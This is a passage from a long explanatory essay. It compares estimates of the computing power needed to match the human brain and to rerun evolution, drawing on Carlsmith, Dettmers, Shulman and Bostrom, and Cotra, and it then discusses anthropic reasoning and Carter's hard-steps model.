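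The amount of computation needed to match the retina itself is even less certain. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion, signalling that something expected has not appeared, and adapting to different lighting. Carlsmith tentatively estimates that neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He treats this as only weak evidence for a high requirement, because the networks may use much more computation than the task requires. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

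He also tries the visual cortex, using an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2. It takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify an image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain is then

10^10 × extra computation needed to match people ÷ share of the brain doing the task.

Carlsmith's middle case assumes that matching human accuracy at classifying images takes 100 times as much computation, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so nobody can say what share of it is used to classify an image.

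### What 20 watts allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much information it can erase with that power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

A watt is one joule per second, so 20 watts can pay for at most

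20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

The limit Sandberg published in 2016 is higher, at 1.6 × 10^22, because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that value with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so it is probably a slip.

If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's power supply of 20 watts. Carlsmith gives about 10^21 for 8-bit operations and 10^19 for the circuits that digital multipliers currently use. Because these figures all assume 20 watts, they do not limit the FLOP/s that a computer with a larger power supply might need to match a brain.

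That limit also assumes that reproducing the brain's work takes no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Physics does not guarantee this. A pendulum swinging in a vacuum loses almost no energy, but a computer has to keep doing arithmetic to track its motion. In theory, a machine can carry out arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits.

The assumption is still plausible, because brain tissue seems to use far more energy than the physical minimum. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum, which they took to be about kT per bit. If that were true of the whole brain, it would handle only about 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^16 bits a second. A computer would then need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s only if reproducing the effect of each bit took over 100,000 FLOP. Several experts were confident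 that the requirement is far below the energy limit. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because he defers to these experts, but he does not regard the limit as proven.

### Moving information

The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity is similar to or lower than that of a V100, an older Nvidia chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. By analogy, 10^14 FLOP/s or less might be enough to match the brain's abilities.

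AI Impacts used a measure called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large random network. Counting each spike that reaches a synapse as one traversal, the brain's rate is

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes/s ≈ 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS.

The supercomputers in the comparison had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, the human brain would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have this ratio.

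The ratio also changes as computers change. In the trends described earlier, computing speed grows threefold every two years and the bandwidth between chips only 1.4-fold. If TEPS kept pace with that bandwidth, the ratio would have risen about 65-fold between 2015 and 2026, and the same method would now give roughly 7 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The estimate therefore depends as much on how engineers build supercomputers as on the brain.

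### Older estimates with newer inputs

Ralph Merkle made three estimates in 1989. In the first, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten spikes a second to get 10^16 synaptic operations a second. In the second, he estimated the energy needed to send a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along the way, and got about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations a second. In the third, he scaled up an estimate of the retina's computation and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second.

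Kurzweil based his 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second on a count of the brain's connections. In 2005 he suggested an upper limit of 10^19 for simulating a particular personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for each synaptic event to cover interactions in the dendrites. He also scaled up models of parts of the brain. A model of how people locate sounds implied 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. Another model simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum with 10^8 calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron, which implies 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. The current count of 86 billion neurons gives nearly the same result.

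Changing the firing rate makes a much bigger difference. The table shows the main estimates recalculated with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, except where it lists another change.

| Estimate | Published operations per second | With newer inputs | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, counting synapses | 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^15 | None |
| Merkle, energy | 2 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^13 to 1.6 × 10^14 | Lennie's rate for the cortex, 0.16 spikes/s |
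| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^15 | None |
| Kurzweil, 2005 upper limit | 10^19 | 10^16 to 10^18 | None |
| Moravec, retina | 10^14 | 10^16 to 10^20 | Neural-network models of the retina |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 | Projected hardware ratio for 2026 |

The updates increase the disagreement between the methods. Lower firing rates reduce the estimates based on counting spikes and synapses, while newer models of the retina and newer hardware raise the others. The fairly close agreement among several older estimates was weak confirmation, because most of them counted spikes and synapses in the same way and would share any error in that approach.

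### How much confidence the numbers deserve

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He gives a probability of less than 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. The probability that the requirement lies between these figures, which are six orders of magnitude apart, could therefore be almost one half.

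He is a philosopher by training and warns that the science is far from settled. He did not try to interview a representative sample of experts, and those he consulted may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates. His method also makes low figures easier to defend, because it is easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than to show that no smaller amount would be.

### A much higher count

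In *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015), Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, the kind of program used to recognise images. Most of his total comes from the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. He assumed 10^8 of these, each with 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites with ten branches apiece, and gave both the synapses and the branches five time steps of history:

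10^8 × (100,000 × 5) × (10,000 × 5) = 2.5 × 10^18.

A few hundred updates a second would bring this close to his total.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, objected to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. Each synapse sits on only one branch, so most of those combinations correspond to nothing in the cell. A program could process each synapse once and then combine the results branch by branch. For a Purkinje cell, that takes about 110,000 steps instead of a billion, or about 9,000 times fewer. The program could also keep a running record of the cell's state instead of comparing every past moment with every other, and skip synapses that have not fired recently.

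Altogether, Byrnes got a figure of roughly 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 50,000 times lower than 10^21. He asked readers not to treat it as his own estimate for the brain, since he meant only to show that the argument for 10^21 fails. His objection to the multiplication is convincing and removes the main support for the higher figure.

Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because it left out learning, protein signalling, gene regulation and glia. He also argued that evolution has heavily optimised the brain because it uses so much energy, so it is naive to expect engineers to match it with much less computation. But the brain had to be built from cells, run on 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, and a design that is excellent under those limits may be a poor one for a machine without them.

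In later comments, Dettmers wrote that he still held his view after five years and expected human-level AI to be physically impossible on conventional computers. He expected heat, the speed of light and the size of atoms to allow only about two more orders of magnitude of improvement. He returned to the physical limits of computation in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). These arguments are about whether machines can reach a given speed, so they do not strengthen the brain estimate.

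Whether machines have reached Dettmers's estimate depends on how their speed is measured. Colossus 2's nominal speed of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s exceeds it. But Dettmers preferred a benchmark that includes the time spent moving data, on which the fastest supercomputer of 2013 reached 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. LineShine's comparable result is 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1/49,000 of his estimate.

### The wrong unit and the missing program

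FLOP/s is a suitable unit for a sufficiency estimate, which assumes only that arithmetic can produce the same results as a brain. Some critics call it the wrong unit because a brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, but the estimate does not depend on how the brain produces its results.

A stronger objection is that memory and data movement also limit brain simulations, and Carlsmith accepts it. He assumes that a machine has enough of everything except arithmetic capacity, so he warns against using his figures alone to judge whether a particular machine could match a brain. He chose FLOP/s because Open Philanthropy wanted to use the figures to estimate the cost of training AI systems.

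A fast enough computer also needs a program, and none of the four methods provides one. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised this, though Moravec argued that computing power determined how fast AI progressed. Training can produce a program that nobody knows how to write by hand, but it takes far more computation than running the program afterwards. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image classifier, takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

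### What current AI systems add

Language models offer a more direct comparison. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person writes, it needs about

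2 × 37 × 10^9 × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s,

plus some extra for keeping track of a long text. That is about 270 times less than 10^15. A newer model that used ten times as many parameters per token would still need less than a twentieth of 10^15 FLOP/s at the same speed. Running many copies at once, or generating tokens faster, would raise the rate in proportion.

The same model illustrates the problem with using FLOP/s as a measure. Holding it in memory at one byte per parameter would take nine H100s, even though its arithmetic would use less than 1% of one chip's theoretical peak FLOP/s.

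When a model does a task as well as a person, the computation it uses per second is enough for that task. This is better evidence than a synapse count because people can test the model. Models from 2025 and 2026 can do much of the programming and competition mathematics that Carlsmith used as examples, so some demanding intellectual work probably takes well under 10^15 FLOP/s.

The comparison provides little evidence about the brain's other abilities, such as controlling a body or learning a lasting skill from a few attempts. A model that fails at one of these may have too little computation, or it may have the wrong training or design.

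Scaling up from language models is difficult for the same reason as scaling up from image classifiers. Nobody knows what share of the brain the model's tasks use, or whether the brain's abilities divide up neatly enough for there to be such a share. If the tasks that DeepSeek-R1 does well used 1% of a person's brain, the computation needed to run it would imply about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s if they used 0.01%.

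## The cost of repeating evolution on a computer

A computer fast enough to match a brain still needs the right program. Natural selection found one without a designer, so some researchers have argued that people with enough computing power could repeat the search in software.

### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

Moravec (1978) argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors struggled until they had engines with enough power for their weight. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He thought the computers of his day were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human vision, and that faster ones would let researchers try methods that were then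 impractical.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a sceptical reply to Moravec's paper. Its file name includes the initials JMC, probably for John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. The writer saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would lead to human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power.

An evolutionary search would avoid part of this objection, because the search itself would find the missing ideas. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers put the case briefly: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, noted that this leaves the method open. Engineers might take evolution's success as a sign that the problem is manageable and solve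 it in their own way, which is the argument from problem difficulty. Or they might run an evolutionary search, which is the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce human intelligence.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection did in our evolutionary past.
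4. Therefore, before long, genetic algorithms will be able to produce systems with human-level intelligence.

The second premise is open to doubt because people would find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, however rarely it does so. The third depends on computing power. Moravec (1998) supported it in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, writing that the capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than the capacity of nervous systems had grown during evolution. But a growth rate is weak evidence for the third premise without an estimate of how much computation evolution used.

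### Shulman and Bostrom's calculation

Shulman and Bostrom leave out the parts of evolution that engineers can skip, such as the chemistry that powers a cell, since computers run on electricity. They count organisms only from the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. This greatly reduces the number of organisms, since about 10^19 insects are alive today, compared with 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other simple cells).

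They then count neurons instead of animals, because the fitness function is usually the most expensive part of an evolutionary search. To score a candidate for intelligence, the program would plausibly have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, the total would be

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons.

This figure is probably high, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons, although a honeybee has almost ten times as many as a fruit fly. Shulman and Bostrom raise it to 10^25 to cover other animals, including birds, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans). Humans add almost nothing to the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

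To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life. The required rate is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron.

The last factor depends on the neuron model. Shulman and Bostrom use about 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple neuron and 1.2 million for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Dividing each neuron into many compartments raises the Hodgkin-Huxley figure by three or four orders of magnitude, while modelling groups of neurons lowers the figure for a simple neuron by two or three orders of magnitude.

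| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in one year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

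The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the inputs, but the lower end should be about 10^34. A rate of 10^31 FLOP/s would allow each neuron one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes. Shulman and Bostrom may have subtracted three orders of magnitude from 10^34 without first multiplying by the 1,000 FLOP/s for a simple neuron.

The slip affects their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards faster chips, would not close the gap between the requirement and the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s. At their rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, computers would take just over a century to reach 10^31 FLOP/s, so the conclusion is barely true for the published lower end. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

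The one-year deadline is arbitrary, so total computation is better for comparison with other estimates. A year is about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total ranges from 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP. Colossus 2, running at its nominal peak, would take nearly seven trillion years to complete the smallest total.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI model with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. It uses six comparisons with biology. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans.

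Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first ones to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. For the typical animal she uses a nematode, a kind of small worm that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumes that each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, roughly one operation a second for each of the 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. The total is

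10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Larger brains add less to the total over so long a period. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, seven billion human brains perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the nematodes' 10^25. But there were no people for most of those 600 million years, whereas tiny animals have probably always been abundant. Cotra says that she did not investigate these inputs thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them.

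The 10^4 FLOP/s figure for a worm is a low functional estimate. Simulating the worm's 300 neurons with single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models would take 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which would raise the anchor to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

| | Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | Cotra's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Main animals counted | 10^19 insects | 10^21 nematodes |
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 |
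| FLOP/s per neuron | 1 to 10^10 | about 30 |
| Duration in seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 | 10^41 |

Cotra's anchor is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, partly by coincidence. She assumes about a thirtieth as many neurons and a third of the time, but about 30 times as much computation per neuron as their least demanding model. The upper end of their range is ten billion times higher, almost entirely because it includes the detailed compartment models used in some emulation estimates.

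Including insects could raise Cotra's total considerably. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s with about 10^11 neurons, each neuron accounts for 10^4 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^24 insect neurons would perform 10^28 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as all the nematodes. But if a typical insect has 3,000 neurons, and each needs only as much computation as a nematode's neuron, insects would add only a tenth to the total.

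### Brute force and the number of creatures

In his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*, the physicist Eric Baum estimated how many designs evolution had tried. Shulman and Bostrom cite his very rough range of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage in which Baum uses 10^35.

Baum compared evolution to a search for a short computer program, written as a string of bits. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so checking every string of 116 bits would take about 10^35 trials. Even 10^40 trials would cover only strings of up to about 133 bits. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or six billion bits. Baum estimated that the program in it takes up only about 80 million bits, but the number of possible strings of that length has about 24 million digits. Evolution therefore cannot have found human beings by trying every possible genome.

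Baum then imagined a method that finds the best n-bit program after only n^4 trials. For 80 million bits, that is

(8 × 10^7)^4 ≈ 4 × 10^31 trials,

which evolution could have managed. The method is hypothetical, so the sum shows only how much better than brute force evolution must have been. Palermo adds that the analogy is imperfect, partly because nature has no single fittest organism for a search to find.

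Natural selection builds on small improvements, a method called hill climbing. This works only if slightly altered versions of a good design are often good too, which depends on how designs are encoded. A computer search that matched evolution's number of trials could still fail if it encoded designs in a way less suited to hill climbing than DNA.

Baum's range is very wide, and its low end is smaller than the number of prokaryotes alive today, so that end cannot include bacteria. Cotra's inputs also imply a number near the low end. If a nematode lives for about 12 days, or 10^6 seconds, 10^31 of them would have lived over the whole period, each requiring 10^10 FLOP.

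### The cost of bodies and environments

Both totals include only the computation inside nervous systems. A computer repeating evolution would also have to simulate animals' bodies and their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that the environment might be at least as complex as the brains in it, in which case the anchor could be too low.

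Cotra assumed that running the AI model would take much more computation than running its environment. That assumption is reasonable for a model that learns from text or abstract mathematics, and she thought such environments would probably be enough to train the kind of AI she had in mind. But an evolutionary search that starts with something like a worm may need a richer environment.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt from a 2023 mentorship programme, collects estimates of the extra computation. Two are based on examples that Sempere suggested. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running it for a billion years would take about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. A global weather model used about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate one day, which comes to about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP for a billion years.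 Either would add less than a trillionth to the evolution anchor.

These figures are too low for the purpose. A weather model contains no food or predators, and the Minecraft figure is for one player's computer. Giving each of 10^21 worms its own copy of the game would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP over 10^16 seconds, tens of millions of times the anchor.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one commenter argued that simulating a detailed world could be feasible. If brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or 10^12 for a square ten metres on a side. The commenter thought this was roughly what a high-end graphics card could do, and probably enough for very detailed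 physics. Another participant questioned whether the squares could be simulated separately, since things move from one to the next.

The budget looks generous for large animals, but small ones would get little of it. There are about two million nematodes per square metre, so each would get only about 4,000 FLOP/s for its surroundings. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered much, but Cotra reached 10^41 by counting computation in worms. If the search can leave them out, there is much less reason to choose 10^41.

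At the other extreme, a blogger known as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation as 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million for other life and the environment, at one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The total is 10^60 FLOP, but they think one FLOP per atom per second is far too low. Sandberg and Bostrom's molecular estimate used 10^18 FLOP per molecule per second, which would raise the total to 10^78 FLOP.

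Shulman and Bostrom doubt that closely copying nature gives the best environment for evolving intelligence. They think a world designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would plausibly be more efficient. They also considered putting the candidates in robot bodies in the real world, but the robots could not run faster than real time, so repeating important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

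Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. A smaller world with fewer animals might be enough, but any estimate of the computing power it needs would rest on a guess about what evolution could have done with less, rather than on what evolution did.

### An estimate from the Earth's energy

Ege Erdil, whose work Ahuja and Schmidt describe, treated the whole Earth as a computer with a limited energy supply to avoid listing everything that evolution computed. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at the temperature of outer space, about 3 kelvins, takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so this energy is enough for at most about 10^47 erasures a year.

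Erdil then made several rough reductions. He took off two or three orders of magnitude because a FLOP involves many erasures, four or five because real systems are far from the physical limit, two or three because most of the energy did not go into evolution, and two because the Earth's surface is about 100 times hotter than space. This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Adding up his ranges gives a billion-year total between 10^43 and 10^46 FLOP.

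Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human brain or body, which gave totals of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They regard these as upper limits, because most of nature probably processes information less efficiently than a person. But if a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, 6 × 10^40 FLOP takes only about 10^27 joules, less than a millionth of the energy that the Earth takes in over a billion years. Such low limits also assume that very little of the Earth's energy went into processing information.

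Simulating a process can also take more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. The swinging pendulum in Carlsmith's report is a simple example. An energy budget therefore cannot put a firm upper limit on the computing power needed to simulate evolution.

### Other omissions and overcounts

Starting the count at the first neuron leaves out about three billion years of earlier evolution. Much of that evolution produced chemistry that a computer doesn't need, but Baum argued that some of it matters for AI because it organised the genome in a way that made later search more effective. Cotra notes that her total also leaves out the precursors of neurons, and that simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

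These omissions could be very large. If 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes each needed just one FLOP per second for three billion years, they would add about 5 × 10^47 FLOP, millions of times the evolution anchor. A designer could avoid this computation by giving the candidates a good code at the start, but someone would have to invent that code.

Both totals also include much computation that did little to produce intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and the higher energy use and slower growth that came with a bigger brain often outweighed the benefits of clever behaviour. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, not on how many a search for intelligence would need.

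The totals also include the computation for every second of every animal's life. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test could evaluate a candidate with far less computation than its brain would use in a lifetime. Testing each animal for 1% of its life would cut the total a hundredfold. However, short tests are better suited to reflexes than to abilities that develop slowly, such as skills that take several years to learn.

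Cotra points out that computers have already matched some products of evolution with much less computation. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, which all the nervous systems in her estimate would perform in a hundredth of a second. If computation were all that mattered, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. The comparison is good evidence that evolution is a computationally inefficient way to produce particular skills, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, which AlphaStar does not have.

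### An estimate or an upper limit

Shulman and Bostrom expect that a well-designed search could save many orders of magnitude, but they admit that they cannot estimate how many. For all they know, it could be 5, 10 or 25. Applied to the corrected totals, the three figures give very different results:

| Orders of magnitude saved | Total FLOP | Time on Colossus 2 at its nominal peak |
|---|---|---|
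| 0 | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 | 7 × 10^12 to 8 × 10^22 years |
| 5 | 3 × 10^36 to 4 × 10^46 | 7 × 10^7 to 8 × 10^17 years |
| 10 | 3 × 10^31 to 4 × 10^41 | 700 to 8 × 10^12 years |
| 25 | 3 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^26 | 20 microseconds to 3 days |

If the computation could be reduced by 25 orders of magnitude, one existing data centre could repeat the search in a few days at most, but if it could be reduced by only five, the same data centre would need at least tens of millions of years. The calculation therefore cannot show whether an evolutionary search is feasible.

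The estimate could still be useful as an upper limit, because savings would only lower the computation needed. The limit would be less reliable if the total left out a large amount of computation, such as that needed to simulate a detailed environment, or if the search succeeds only on rare planets. Cotra gave a probability of about 10% that training with 2020 methods would take more computation than her evolution anchor allows, and thought 25% would also be defensible. She widened her range of estimates to allow for errors in the inputs, but did not add a separate amount for the environment.

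Shulman and Bostrom conclude that repeating evolution by straightforward simulation is far out of reach, and that the argument from evolutionary algorithms may require cutting the computation by as much as 30 orders of magnitude. Because they have no estimate of how much it can be cut, they turn to the argument from problem difficulty, which needs no figure for computing power but still assumes that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.

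## Whether evolution's success shows that intelligence is easy to find

According to the argument from problem difficulty, if blind trial and error could find a design for human intelligence, such designs cannot be extremely hard to find, and engineers should be able to find one too. In Shulman and Bostrom's version, the first two premises are the same as in the argument from evolutionary algorithms: evolution produced human intelligence, and so the task was not hard for evolution. The third premise is that engineers would not find such a task extremely difficult either, and the fourth is that, if so, they will probably manage it fairly soon.

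The third premise depends on how engineers compare with evolution. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman writes that engineers have theory and foresight, and have achieved things that were hard for evolution, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But they have far less time and far fewer trials. Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about engineers needs its own evidence. If engineers are assumed to be clever enough to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, the evolutionary part of the argument becomes unnecessary.

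Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

### Why one success is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, evolution needs extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and does so on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers can be observed.

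Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence in bats and dolphins is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The existence of human intelligence isn't evidence in the same way, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved.

The bias also affects estimates of computing power. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP covers the computation done by nervous systems over one planet's history. If only one such planet in a million produces intelligence, a program that reran that history until intelligence appeared would need a million runs on average, or 10^47 FLOP, and 10^41 would be far too low to serve as an upper limit.

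The one-in-10^1000 case requires an enormous universe, because at those odds the observable universe would almost certainly contain no civilisations. Some cosmological theories do describe a universe that is infinite or large enough for such events to happen somewhere.

### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if chosen at random from all observers in some reference class, such as all members of evolved civilisations. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist.

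Suppose there are 10,000 planets with life, two hypotheses about intelligence seem equally likely at first, and every civilisation has the same number of people.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that produce a civilisation | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of civilisations | 1,000 | 10 |
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99% | 1% |

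On both hypotheses, everyone in the reference class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so under SSA, observing that it evolved on ours doesn't change the probability of either hypothesis. Under SIA, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the number of observers in our situation. That gives odds of 0.5 × 1,000 to 0.5 × 10, or 100 to 1.

Under SSA, people can still learn from features that intelligence does not require. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Finding echolocation on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

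SIA makes this kind of biological evidence almost irrelevant. If the hard hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on one in 10^1000 planets, SIA favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of about 10^1000. Biological evidence that favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one would only reduce that factor to 10^976. However, SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution. Intelligence took billions of years to appear on Earth, and nobody has seen signs of aliens, which fits poorly with intelligence arising quickly on nearly every planet.

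Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should suspect tails. The analogy is disputable because the person called already existed and could have noticed not getting a call, while people who never exist can't notice anything.

Some people reject SIA because it supports strong conclusions about biology with little biological evidence. Shulman calls it "almost an a priori argument". SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. People who accept SIA despite these objections have a strong reason to accept the second premise. For everyone else, the case for that premise depends on what happened on Earth, particularly when each stage of evolution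 occurred and which abilities evolved more than once.

### Why improbable steps tend to be evenly spaced

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is rare. Nothing in biology suggests that the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the time a planet stays habitable, so it could easily be much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared early in the Earth's history. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to do so late. People did appear late, so Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

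Carter attributed the difficulty to a few essential "hard steps". His later update, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences for timing in 1998 with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so most attempts fail. In one successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks opened faster than the rest, but the three hard ones took similar times. A lock that took a million years on average would also take a similar time in a successful attempt, because an attempt succeeds only if that lock happens to open within the hour.

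The mathematics is short. Suppose there are n hard steps and T years available. Once the previous step is complete, step i has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening each year. The probability density for any particular sequence of times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is then approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ.

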